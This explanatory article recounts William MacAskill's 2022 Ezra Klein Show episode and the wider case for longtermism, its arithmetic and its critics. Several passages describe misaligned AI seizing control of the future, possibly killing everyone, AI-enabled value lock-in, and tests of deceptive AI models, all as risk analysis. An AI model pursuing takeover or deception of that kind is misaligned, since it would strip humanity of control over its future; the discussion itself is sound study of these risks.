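# Will MacAskill on The Ezra Klein Show in 2022: longtermism, existential risk and Klein's doubts

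## What was the 2022 episode about?

On 9 August 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill was the guest on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast hosted by the columnist Ezra Klein. In the episode, "Three Sentences That Could Change the World — and Your Life", they discussed longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. MacAskill's book on the subject, *What We Owe the Future*, came out a week later.

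Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement and research field that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. MacAskill helped start the movement, which first became known for causes such as providing mosquito nets to prevent malaria. By 2022 many of its leaders were focusing much of their attention on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes futures in which people survive but things go permanently wrong, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that never falls. The main candidates on MacAskill's website are advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pathogens, nuclear war, extreme climate change and global totalitarianism.

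### Host and guest

Klein became known as a political blogger in the mid-2000s, ran Wonkblog at The Washington Post and co-founded the news site Vox in 2014. He later left Vox to become a columnist and podcast host at The New York Times (TheWrap, *Vox Co-Founder Ezra Klein Exits to Become NY Times Columnist, Podcast Host*). While at Vox, he helped start Future Perfect, a section that covers the news from the perspective of effective altruism. Dylan Matthews and Elbert Ventura led the section when it opened in October 2018 with philanthropic backing, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018).

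Kelsey Piper, one of the section's writers, described its origins in a talk titled *Future Perfect*. Matthews and Klein had covered Senate procedure together at the Post, and Matthews would sometimes ask whether any of it was really important. Klein replied that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria. Piper, an effective altruist, considered Klein one too.

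Klein's interest went beyond malaria. In early 2021, a few weeks into his job at the Times, he gave a long interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill had co-founded. Klein had approached the podcast himself. He said he worried that journalists were "missing the thread of our own era", and compared how many words American newspapers had published on tax policy in five years with how many they had published on CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. An editor who wants to resist the news cycle needs a theory of what will turn out to matter. Klein admitted that he found this hard, and didn't know whether to put scarce attention into AI, CRISPR, cell-based meat or antibiotic resistance. MacAskill was a natural guest because his book offered an answer to roughly that question.

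MacAskill was 35 that summer and an associate professor at Oxford. As a graduate student there, he had met the philosopher Toby Ord, who had promised to give away more than half of his future earnings. In 2009 the two launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to charity. *Want to Do More Good?*, a Time magazine profile (Bajekal, 2022), describes what followed. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named after the length of an average working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012 as an umbrella body for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. By 2022 MacAskill was living on £26,000 a year and giving away the rest. He left Oxford in 2024 and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation he co-founded.

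### From malaria nets to the far future

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) describes the Against Malaria Foundation as the classic effective altruist cause. The foundation buys mosquito nets and distributes them in sub-Saharan Africa and other affected regions. A net costs very little and may save a life, and the movement looks for this ratio of value to cost. According to Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022), the early idea was that if $4,000 can save a life in Uganda, a person with $4,000 to give ought to send it there.

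The same reasoning applies to causes other than malaria. Effective altruists judge a cause by how much good could come of working on it, how solvable it is and how few resources it already has, and they think money should move if another cause does better on those criteria. MacAskill recalls the focus widening from the choice of charity to the choice of career and then to the choice of which global problem to work on. Work on behalf of future generations gets few resources because they can't vote or lobby and almost nobody represents them. MacAskill pointed out to Bajekal that the world spends far more on humanitarian aid than on pandemic preparedness, AI safety and the prevention of nuclear war, so moving even a little money "on the margin" could have an outsize effect.

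MacAskill took a long time to accept this himself. In *The Case for Longtermism*, his Times essay of 5 August 2022, he contrasts the tangible results of bed nets and deworming pills with the thought of helping unknown people in the future, which at first "left me cold". His main reservation was that even if future generations matter, he didn't see what anyone could do for them. He came round as he learned about events, mostly involving new technology, that might occur fairly soon and shape everything afterwards. His change of mind therefore depended a good deal on a factual claim about this century, and someone who shared his moral premises but doubted that claim could keep buying bed nets instead.

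Much of the movement's money still went to causes such as bed nets. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave out more than $440 million in 2021. By Bajekal's figures, a third of it went to global health and development, 28% to longtermist work and 18% to animal welfare. The newer FTX Future Fund, financed by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, favoured longtermist work much more heavily. Some members feared that the movement would neglect the urgent suffering that had drawn them to it. Critics outside the movement were blunter. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* contrasts the MacAskill of *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 book on immediate and measurable benefits, with a man who now seemed to be peering at deep space through an enormous telescope.

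### The three sentences and the questions

This account of the episode is based on its published notes, not a transcript. MacAskill's answers to the questions in the notes come from interviews he gave and essays he published elsewhere that summer.

The recording lasts about 68 minutes. The notes, which The New York Times published as *Three Sentences That Could Change the World*, open with those three sentences. The first two are "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." The third is that "we can make their lives better". Klein says in his introduction that this may all sound obvious, but that taking it seriously is radical, because if future people vastly outnumber the living, most of what we argue about becomes less important. He calls MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) "the best distillation of the longtermist worldview I've read", and he also supplied a blurb for it,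 promising readers a changed sense of "how grand the sweep of human history could be". Klein was a sympathetic host, and the notes include questions that longtermism raises but no objections to it.

One of these is how to weigh the concerns of future generations against those of living people. MacAskill answered this in two ways within ten days. In the Times essay he denied that longtermism means sacrificing the present and stressed that some actions help both groups. Burning less fossil fuel, for example, prevents deaths from air pollution now and leaves a better climate later. Then, in *The best books on Longtermism*, published on 15 August, Sophie Roell, editor of the website Five Books, asked him whether money spent on stopping a rogue AI isn't money taken from children with malaria. He replied that every choice of cause leaves somebody out. A donor who pays for malaria treatment in one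 country is not helping people in the next country, or paying for girls' schooling. He called the choice between relieving present suffering and producing long-lasting benefit "a super hard question", and thought the case for long-lasting benefit was very strong for anyone who takes future generations' interests seriously. Some actions do help both groups, but that doesn't tell a donor which cause to choose when the two compete for the same money.

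MacAskill recommended three books on the show, and one of them, *The Scout Mindset* by the podcaster Julia Galef, bears on this difficulty. Galef contrasts a soldier, who defends a position at all costs, with a scout, who wants to find out what is there. MacAskill told Roell that people easily reason like scouts when little is at stake, but turn into soldiers when lives are at stake. Yet a wrong priority does the most damage in those cases, since it may mean helping ten people instead of a hundred.

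Another question in the notes is what we do today that our descendants will see the way we see slavery. The notes don't name a practice, but MacAskill's other remarks from that month make factory farming a likely candidate. He treated it as a trend to reverse in the Times essay, and suggested to Roell that if the Industrial Revolution had happened in India, people might now see factory farming as an impossible dystopia. Klein, a vegan who had told 80,000 Hours that the amount of animal suffering was "unfathomable", would not have needed much persuading.

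The comparison with slavery also explains why *Moral Capital* was on the list. In it, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the British abolition of slavery could easily never have happened. MacAskill told Roell that he at first found the idea "mad" because he had assumed that economic change made abolition more or less inevitable. He changed his mind partly because of the Netherlands, a rich and industrialising country with no comparable movement, where one attempt at a petition achieved very little. He came to think it "not at all a crazy view" that without a particular campaign, legal slavery might still be widespread. If that is right, changing a society's values is one of the more lasting things a person can do, because the change might not have happened otherwise. But one comparison between two countries is not strong evidence by itself, and MacAskill presented the claim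 about a single campaign only as a possibility.

Much of the conversation seems to have been about abolition and the "plasticity" of certain periods, meaning that values and institutions can still change before they become fixed. *What We Owe the Future updated media list* (2022), whose compiler had listened to the episode, highlights both topics.

The notes also include the question of who the "moral weirdos" of our own time are, and whether we should pay them more attention. The phrase suits people whose convictions seem eccentric in their own time but obvious to later generations. MacAskill keeps portraits of three people who roughly fit that description on his desk in Oxford, where Bajekal saw them: Mozi, the ancient Chinese philosopher who taught equal concern for everyone; Benjamin Lay, a Quaker and early opponent of slavery; and Irena Sendler, who rescued Jews during the Second World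 War. Such convictions can take a long time to gain acceptance. Quakers in Germantown petitioned against slavery in 1688, but Britain didn't abolish it in its empire until 1833, and Saudi Arabia didn't until 1962. MacAskill favours gradual change over revolution because of this example. It doesn't help much with identifying people like Lay today, since most eccentric moral views of 1688 presumably never gained acceptance.

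The remaining questions are practical ones about which areas to focus on, which policies to push and which careers to choose. Ord's *The Precipice*, the third recommendation, surveys existential risks, from asteroids and supervolcanoes to engineered pathogens and AI systems that don't share human goals, and what people can do about them. MacAskill regards it as a complement to his own book. His Times essay proposes fairly concrete policies on disease. He wants constant monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, better protective equipment for essential workers, and, if they prove safe, far-ultraviolet lamps, which can sterilise the air in a room. He is vaguer about AI. The essay calls for technical research and new systems of governance, and when Roell asked what a brilliant polymath should work on, MacAskill chose AI governance partly because he did not know what the right policies were.

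For everyone else, MacAskill set out a method in June in Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022). He recommends trying out promising paths without committing much to them, then spending a few years on one that could go very well, with a backup plan in case it doesn't, and finally using the skills and standing acquired to work on the most pressing problems. Personal fit matters too. The advice is sensible, and a reader could follow nearly all of it without being a longtermist.

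AI barely appears in the notes themselves. It is in the title of one of three earlier episodes that the notes list as "mentioned", "Is A.I. the Problem? Or Are We?" Another, "How to Do The Most Good", is Klein's conversation with the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. The New York Times' transcript of it is titled *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*.

### A book launch in August

Listeners who followed the news that week could have seen the three sentences several times. PopMatters' *Could Longtermism Cause Short-Term Damage?* quotes them from the book, where they appear under the heading "The Silent Billions" and the last one refers to lives going "better". MacAskill used them again in the Times essay, four days before the episode. The essay was adapted from the book and was due to be the cover story of that weekend's Sunday Opinion section, according to *The Case for Longtermism in The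 New York Times* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The New Yorker's profile, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (2022), appeared around the same time and ran in the magazine's 15 August issue. The question in its standfirst is whether followers who once set out to help the global poor and now worry about runaway AI have seen the threats clearly or lost their way. Bajekal's profile, a Time cover story, went online the day after Klein's episode. The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris released an interview on 14 August, Making Sense's *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022), and the economist Tyler Cowen had recorded one on 7 July, Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). By 23 September, the forum's media list included 21 podcasts and 32 articles.

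This coverage was planned. In a review read on the SSC Podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander joked that if the point of a book is its publicity campaign, then MacAskill was "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". He attributed the coverage to a well-funded, well-organised movement that had decided to make longtermism famous. The philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic, likewise describes a "blitz of largely positive media attention" in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Dylan Matthews, an insider of nearly ten years, explained why the attention was also bringing enemies in a Vox article excerpted in the forum post *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*. He observes that a few philosophy enthusiasts giving away modest incomes had never seemed worth attacking, but a multi-billion-dollar operation seeking influence in American politics did.

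## How does the argument for longtermism work, and where does AI come in?

MacAskill's three sentences are the premises of an argument for longtermism. None of them mentions AI, but he uses it to support the third, because he thinks advanced AI is one of the few developments whose effects could last for millions of years.

### What each premise assumes

"Future people count" means that a harm matters no less because it happens later. MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will cut herself on the pieces, it makes no difference whether she does so next week or in a century. Anyone who accepts this can't discount people's wellbeing merely because it lies in the future. The jurist Richard Posner discounts it by about 2% a year in a book on global catastrophes that MacAskill discussed with 80,000 Hours in August 2022. At that rate the whole future,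 however long, counts for about as much as fifty years of the present, and extinction no longer stands out from other disasters. MacAskill doesn't claim that we must give everyone equal weight, though. In his book, he accepts that we may favour family and friends, and owe something extra to people who have benefited us.

"There could be a lot of them" is partly a factual claim about how long humanity could last and partly a moral claim that numbers matter, so saving ten people from a fire is better than saving one. MacAskill gives some probability to extinction within our lifetimes and some to humanity lasting for enormous spans of time. He isn't predicting that humanity will survive for a long time, but the enormous spans dominate the average. A 10% chance of lasting 500 million years is enough to give humanity a life expectancy of 50 million years.

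"We can make their lives better" is the hardest of the three to establish. Almost everything we do affects the far future, but this claim requires effects that last, and someone has to be able to tell beforehand whether they will be good. Many kinds of progress don't have lasting effects. MacAskill thinks faster economic growth only brings forward a level of wealth that civilisation would reach within some thousands of years anyway. He takes a similar view of inventions. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agronomist Norman Borlaug, whom some people credit with saving a billion lives, saved perhaps tens of millions, because others would soon have made similar advances.

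The conclusion is weaker than strong longtermism, which makes the long-term future the top priority rather than one of several. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he defends only the weaker view because he is much more confident of it and thinks the difference hardly matters yet. He guessed that society spends 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and said he would be "a very happy man" if that rose to 1%. He doesn't know whether the share should stop rising at 1%, 10% or 50%.

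If someone accepts the premises, that future people outnumber us by thousands to one and that we can reliably help them, it isn't obvious why those people's interests should be only one priority among several. MacAskill had argued for the strong view in an academic paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In the book he holds back because he isn't sure enough of the reasoning.

### The numbers

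The published notes to Klein's episode put the number of future people in the tens of trillions, but also at about a million for each person now alive. These figures are inconsistent, because with 8 billion people alive, 80 trillion future people would be 10,000 for each of them, and a million for each would be 8 quadrillion.

Both figures are in MacAskill's book, but they belong to different scenarios. He gets 80 trillion by supposing that humanity keeps its present population and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species. Humanity has existed for 300,000 of those years. If 8 billion people are replaced every 73 years, which is today's life expectancy, the remaining 700,000 years produce about 77 trillion people. He gets the million-to-one ratio by supposing that we last as long as the Earth stays habitable, which is hundreds of millions of years.

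Other writers have made similar calculations. Our World in Data, a research website, assumes a larger population and longer lives. The philosopher Kieran Setiya assumes a much smaller population in his review of the book for Boston Review, which also appears on The Daily Eudemon as *The New Moral Mathematics*.

| Scenario | Future people | For each person alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Setiya: a million more years at a tenth of today's population | 8 trillion | 1,000 |
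| MacAskill: a typical mammal's lifespan at today's population | 80 trillion | 10,000 |
| Our World in Data: 800,000 more years, 11 billion people living to 88 | 100 trillion | 12,500 |
| MacAskill: as long as the Earth is habitable | 8 quadrillion or more | 1 million or more |

Longtermists turn these numbers into a reason for acting by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that 80 trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction this century, and none if it doesn't. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 80 million expected lives. Early effective altruists quoted a cost of $4,000 to save a life in Uganda. At that price, saving 80 million people would cost $320 billion.

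The calculation depends on many assumptions. Someone must be able to bring about the reduction in risk and know that they have done so. The future lives must be good, and a life that never begins must count as a loss comparable to a death. Multiplying probability by value must be the right way to make decisions even when the probability is very small.

The argument also depends on nothing else wiping humanity out soon afterwards. If each later century carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about a hundred more centuries, and the future would hold about 800 billion people. The same one-in-a-million reduction would then be worth 800,000 lives, a hundredth of the original 80 million. To get anywhere near the original figure, the later risk has to fall well below one in ten thousand a century. MacAskill seems to have something like this in mind when he says the future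 could be very big if we reach "a kind of safe place", but expecting the risk to fall that far is a substantial forecast in its own right.

### Survival, trajectory and AI

MacAskill sees two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to prevent extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The other is to improve civilisation's trajectory, so that the people who live in the future have better lives.

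Engineered pandemics threaten humanity's survival. MacAskill expects that biologists will soon be able to make a pathogen as lethal as Ebola and as contagious as measles. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where users put the chance that a pandemic will kill more than 95% of people this century at almost 1%. In this case there is no doubt that the effect would last, because extinction is irreversible.

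It is more doubtful that a change in trajectory would last, because values and institutions change all the time. MacAskill's answer is value lock-in, an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. He told Patel that if communism had won the ideological contest of the twentieth century, a world government based on it could have used anti-ageing technology, cloning or AI to keep that society going for ever.

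Lock-in would be dangerous even if the people in control meant well. MacAskill asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to picture second-century Rome about to invent an incredibly powerful technology. A tenth of the population owned slaves, and the elite went to the Colosseum to watch people die. He would worry about what Nero or Caligula might do with human-level AI, even if it stayed entirely under their control. He thinks we are better than the Romans but still very far from the best moral views.

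AI matters for both survival and trajectory. In the same interview, MacAskill said that once AI does research and development itself, technological progress could become much faster, and AI systems might go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it in a short time. If these systems were misaligned, meaning their aims conflicted with human interests, they could take control of the future and perhaps kill everyone. He was happy to call this "The Terminator scenario". He put the chance of such a takeover at about 3%, and thought it a toss-up whether it would kill people or only disempower them.

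That implies a chance of about 1.5% that AI kills us all, close to the Metaculus figure for pandemics. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the AI figure is MacAskill's own guess, while the Metaculus figure is a crowd's forecast of a disaster that could leave hundreds of millions of people alive. A 1.5% risk also wouldn't make AI the most likely cause of any particular person's death. MacAskill thought he had about a 20% chance of dying of cancer.

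AI is also the most plausible means of lock-in. Dictators die, and their followers never share their beliefs exactly. An AI system could avoid both problems, because its owners can copy it exactly, keep backups and restore the original if a copy changes. A regime that used such systems for enforcement could preserve its values for as long as the machines ran.

MacAskill sees AI takeover mainly as a question of civilisation's trajectory. He argues that even if AI killed every human, some kind of civilisation would continue and pursue the AI's goals, and that it would matter morally what those goals were.

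### Is it good to create happy people?

Setiya warned in his review that moral arithmetic can be no better than its axioms. One axiom behind the figure of 80 million lives is that creating a happy person makes the world better. Many people don't believe this. They think we have reason to make people happy, but that the happiness a new person would have is no reason to create them. On their view, extinction would be terrible for everyone it killed, but people who never exist lose nothing. Cutting the risk by one in a million would then be worth 8,000 expected lives, all among the 8 billion people now living.

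In reply to this view, MacAskill argues that you clearly shouldn't create someone who would live for ten years in the most extreme suffering, because that life would be so bad for them. He suggests that good lives should be treated the same way, and asks us to imagine a life in which every day is as good as our own best day. He thinks it is a loss if nobody gets to live it. This has some force, but a critic can accept the point about misery and reject the one about happiness, because the person in agony has a complaint against whoever created them, while nobody exists to complain about not having been created.

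MacAskill's view also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If adding happy people always makes the world better, then a vast enough population with lives barely worth living is better than 10 trillion people in bliss. MacAskill told Conversations with Tyler that accepting this conclusion is the least bad option in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Philosophers have formally proved that every theory in the field has some very unintuitive consequence.

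His second reply is that longtermism doesn't depend on the answer. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still prefer a flourishing future to a perpetual dictatorship, given that many people will live in one or the other. This seems right, but it only supports the case for improving the trajectory. The huge numbers attached to preventing extinction still depend on the disputed axiom. Even the case for improving the trajectory needs some qualification, because different histories produce different people. A better trajectory mostly replaces one set of future people with a happier set, rather than improving the lives of particular people.

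Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that people don't need a theory about future generations to be alarmed by extinction risk, since some put it at 10% or more within their lifetimes. MacAskill agreed that reducing such risks would be extremely good even considering only the coming century. But because his own estimates were lower, he didn't think it would be the very best thing to do unless the far future counted too.

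Treating survival as a benefit also requires expecting future lives to be good on balance. MacAskill expects this, mainly because plenty of people pursue good things for their own sake, while hardly anyone pursues bad things that way. He concedes the evidence is weak. In a survey he described, 16% of American respondents said their lives contained more suffering than happiness, and about 40% said the opposite.

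### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Expected value reasoning can make almost any small probability decisive if the possible outcome is valuable enough. Pascal's wager is the classic case. If God has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing and heaven has infinite value, religion outweighs everything else, including longtermism. When Tyler Cowen pressed him in July 2022, MacAskill admitted that he gets off "the train to crazy town" before reaching that conclusion.

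Cowen also offered him a bet in which a demon has a 51% chance of doubling the world and otherwise destroys it. MacAskill didn't want to take it, though he thought refusing would be hard to defend in theory. He wanted better odds, so Cowen raised them to 90% but had him play 200 times. Each round increases the expected value by 80%, yet the chance that anything is left after 200 rounds is about one in 1.4 billion.

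Cowen concluded that utilitarian reasoning works for questions such as rent control and tariffs but stops applying at very large scales. MacAskill found this ad hoc. If saving ten lives is better than saving one, at what number would the reasoning break down? He suspected that the fault lies in how expected value theory trades very low probabilities against very large amounts of value. He didn't offer a rule for when a probability is too low to count, so his own stopping point looks a bit ad hoc too.

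His more practical defence is that the risks aren't tiny. In a passage of the book that The Conversation quotes, he argues that even a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction this century would be serious, and his estimate for AI takeover was thirty times that. This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but a single donor or researcher changes the risk by far less than one in a thousand, so they still face tiny probabilities. They are rather like a voter, who almost certainly won't decide the election but isn't foolish to vote. The comparison only works if many people's efforts together reduce the risk.

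### Can anyone predict the effects?

Wiblin put this objection to MacAskill in terms of feedback, saying that someone trying to improve the world ten thousand years from now, unlike a doctor who sees whether a patient recovers, never learns the result and may be as likely to do harm as good. MacAskill called it "a great objection".

His first answer was that everyone is in the same position, because saving a child with a bed net also has consequences that last for centuries, and nobody can check whether those are good. Assuming they cancel out is itself a bold claim. But this will only trouble someone who already believes that most of what matters lies in the far future, since a donor who wanted to save the child has succeeded and has trial data to show it.

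He added that if our efforts made no predictable difference, nothing we chose would matter from a long-term point of view. So we may as well act as if careful, well-meaning people do slightly better than chance. That gives longtermists a reason to keep trying, but not much reason to take resources away from bed nets.

MacAskill is most troubled by a historical version of this worry. John Stuart Mill and other early utilitarians briefly took a longtermist view and wanted Britain to keep coal in the ground for future generations. They badly underestimated the reserves and misunderstood the economics, and if they had got their way, they might have slowed the Industrial Revolution. MacAskill can imagine people in a hundred years looking back with similar amazement at a generation that thought AI and pandemics were what to focus on. He also raised the possibility that people like him speed up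 AI's development by dwelling on its power.

This worry leads him to value actions that look good from many points of view. Clean energy is his favourite example. It benefits health and the climate, leaves coal for survivors who might have to rebuild after a collapse, and deprives authoritarian governments of oil and gas money. He puts reducing the risk of war in the same category. Work on AI is much harder to defend in this way, because its value depends heavily on what AI turns out to be like and when it arrives.

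### MacAskill's view of AI since 2022

MacAskill's view of when human-level AI might arrive has changed a lot. In 2017 a few people he respected were arguing for a 50% chance of it within five years. He looked into it, wasn't convinced, and the research grew into *What We Owe the Future*. By 2025 he was telling 80,000 Hours that we should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within five years or less, and he had reorganised his work around what he called "AGI preparedness". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled humans across a wide range of mental tasks.

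In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to it, but once AI's labour rivals that of all human researchers, the total will grow much faster. They think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Human deliberation wouldn't speed up to match. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

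MacAskill and Moorhouse regard AI takeover as a major and neglected risk, but as one of many. They are arguing against an all-or-nothing view, in which we either fail to align AI and lose control for good, or succeed and then have it solve our other problems. Their list also includes new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, and the possibility that a leader with a perfectly loyal automated army would no longer need anyone's support. We would also have to decide what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. Some of these problems can't wait for a superintelligent adviser, because it may be impossible to agree on sharing power after one side has it.

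They call such problems grand challenges, and define them as developments where our decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can use the same concept for that period. The argument therefore depends less on the three premises than it did in 2022, and more on the forecast about AI. A reader who has no opinion about 80 trillion future people could still take the whole list seriously, provided they accept that forecast.

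MacAskill's interest has also shifted from survival towards trajectory. In August 2025 MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, presented improving the future as a complement to preventing catastrophe. He went further in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), written with Guive Assadi. Their target is a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, called Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They split the benefit of any action into two parts:

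benefit = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. x marks the action, and b marks what happens without it. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if we avoid catastrophe.

In one of their examples, terrorists with bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse. If a surviving future without that government is worth 100, someone following maxipok would still form the government, even though doing so gains 1 from the lower risk and loses 5 from the worse trajectory.

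MacAskill and Assadi question two assumptions that would support Bostrom's rule. The first is that nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless, so that only the odds between them matter. They doubt this partly because groups with quite different values may end up dividing the future's resources between them. The second is that nothing short of extinction has lasting effects. They argue that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and that anyone who believes only the end of civilisation has lasting effects should stop prioritising AI alignment, since a civilisation run by AI would still be a civilisation.

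MacAskill doesn't claim to know what kind of future we should lock in. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had no clue what a good society of humans and far more capable AIs would look like. According to the interview summary *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he proposes aiming in the meantime for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good without first settling what that is.

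## What did Klein doubt before FTX collapsed?

Klein voiced doubts about longtermism, as a friend of the idea, well before he interviewed MacAskill. When Wiblin asked him for a critique on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2021, he replied, "I don't think I have a critique of it, to be honest." After raising a couple of objections, he said he would rather be longtermism's ally in public debate than poke holes in it. That October, in *How to Do the Most Good*, Klein (2021) said that effective altruism had influenced him for five or six years. He had also given a lot of his own money through GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. His guest was GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who by then was co-running Open Philanthropy.

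Klein didn't dispute that future people matter, but he doubted that anyone knows how to help them. He also found some forecasts about AI hard to believe. Most of his other complaints were about how longtermists talk to the public and to one another.

### People who are suffering now

Wiblin had complained that politics lacks a vision of how good life could be in a few hundred years, once technology has cured most diseases and ended factory farming. Klein thought this was a tricky thing to say during the pandemic, when many people were out of work or hadn't hugged their parents in a year. He said they stop listening and "get really angry." He thought anyone who wants to talk to people about their descendants has to show some concern for the people themselves first.

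Klein therefore asked for five-year and ten-year views as well as a 200-year one. He thought people sometimes "throw the ball too far down the field" on technology. One of his examples was meat grown from cells or made from plants. Within about ten years it could give people cheaper food, replace terrible slaughterhouse jobs and make another pandemic less likely.

This is an objection to longtermism's politics, since voters' dislike of hearing about future people doesn't make those people matter less. But Klein doesn't entirely separate politics from merit. When Wiblin proposed letting sellers charge far more for masks in a pandemic, Klein answered that a policy that provokes an overwhelming backlash isn't a good policy. By that standard, public anger would count against the claim that we can make future lives better, because much of what MacAskill proposes needs governments to act.

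In 2022 MacAskill mainly answered that he saw a "remarkable overlap" between what helps people now and what helps future generations. The lamps he recommended in the Times essay as a defence against pandemics could also eliminate ordinary respiratory diseases, if they prove safe. He told 80,000 Hours that particulates from fossil fuels kill about 3.5 million people a year, which is a strong reason to give up these fuels even if we ignore climate change.

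A politician could defend both policies without mentioning the far future, so this partly answers Klein's objection. But in the same interview MacAskill said it would be "extremely suspicious and surprising" if the best thing for the very long term were also the best thing for the very short term. The two statements are compatible, because a policy can be good for both without being best for both. Still, short-term and long-term priorities must differ at some point, and somebody who lost their job in 2021 probably wouldn't put AI governance first.

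MacAskill also hoped that longtermism could unite people across party lines. He told Publishers Weekly about a study in which people on the left and right differed surprisingly little in their visions of a good future. That may be true, but people who agree on what a good future looks like can still resent hearing about it while they are unemployed.

The journalist Robert Wright took the political point further in Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism*, a reply to the Times essay. He argues that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen within a decade or two, so concern for oneself and one's children ought to be enough motive to prevent them, but evidently isn't. He cites Joan Rohlfing, head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear event this century at 40% and still found little money for prevention. If that risk doesn't move people, Wright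 doubts it will help to add that the same war threatens people in 2323, which might even make a near danger sound remote.

Wright accepts MacAskill's moral argument but questions its value as a rallying cry, which is close to Klein's position. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he makes the long-term case anyway because people who understand the ultimate goal can change course when the facts change. Those who have only learned to support a particular policy, he said, may carry on with it after it has stopped making sense. This is a good reason to teach longtermism to researchers and donors, but it's less clear that voters need it.

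### Missing the main story

Klein also had the opposite worry, that journalists were writing about tax rates while something much bigger went on around them. He told Wiblin that this happens partly because of inertia. An issue that used to be important keeps its congressional committees, think tanks and lobbyists, which continue to supply reporters with stories. In early 2021 AI had very few such groups, although Klein thought it would matter more over the next 10 or 15 years than marginal changes in taxation.

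Klein doubted that knowing about a danger in advance was enough. Years before Covid, he had made a video with Bill Gates about the next pandemic, and it got millions of views, yet Vox didn't immediately recognise the real one when it started. He would tell anyone who asked that antibiotic resistance was a terrible looming problem, but he wondered whether he acted as if he believed it. And if he kept writing columns about frightening things, readers might stop paying attention.

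Klein's two worries conflict less than they seem, since both lead him to look ten or twenty years ahead. Even with AI, he thought extinction risk got too much coverage compared with what the technology might do in the next 20 years. MacAskill argued in 2022 that the events deciding the long-term future could happen soon. If MacAskill is right, a longtermist and someone who looks as far ahead as Klein does should be watching many of the same things.

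Some of the questions in the episode notes, The New York Times' *Three Sentences That Could Change the World — and Your Life*, seem to continue these concerns. The question of how to weigh future generations against living people restates the political problem as a moral one, and the question of which areas to focus on is the editor's problem. This connection is an inference, because the notes don't explain where the questions came from.

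### Bed nets and killer AI

Klein observed that effective altruists tend either to favour proven measures such as bed nets, which randomised trials show to save lives, or to become "obsessed with much more speculative threats", such as AI that kills everyone. GiveWell estimated the cost of the proven measures at $3,000 to $5,000 for each life saved. Klein raised objections to both approaches. One criticism he put to Karnofsky was that GiveWell looks only at work whose effects are easy to measure, which leaves out efforts such as averting a war, since nobody can test them in a randomised trial.

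Klein objected that the speculative side of longtermism leads to "mathematical moral blackmail", in which the sheer number of possible future people seems to outweigh anything we could do for people today. He told Wiblin he didn't accept this, partly because we don't understand very well how to affect future people's lives. This doubt does concern whether longtermism is true, particularly its claim that we can make future lives better.

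Klein borrowed an example from his former colleague Dylan Matthews. Suppose there is $5 billion to spend on either a longtermist project or an allowance for children. The allowance might do more for the long term, because healthier and better-educated children could use the better resources available thirty years from now.

MacAskill had once thought something similar. He told 80,000 Hours that when he first heard about existential risk from Toby Ord in 2009, he thought focusing on it was "totally crackpot". He thought that even if the far future mattered enormously, economic growth and better education might be the best ways to help it. He changed his mind partly because he decided that faster growth has no lasting effect. The alternatives had also become more concrete. In 2009 the field had mostly consisted of people speculating on blogs, but by 2022 researchers could run experiments to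 test whether AI models behaved deceptively.

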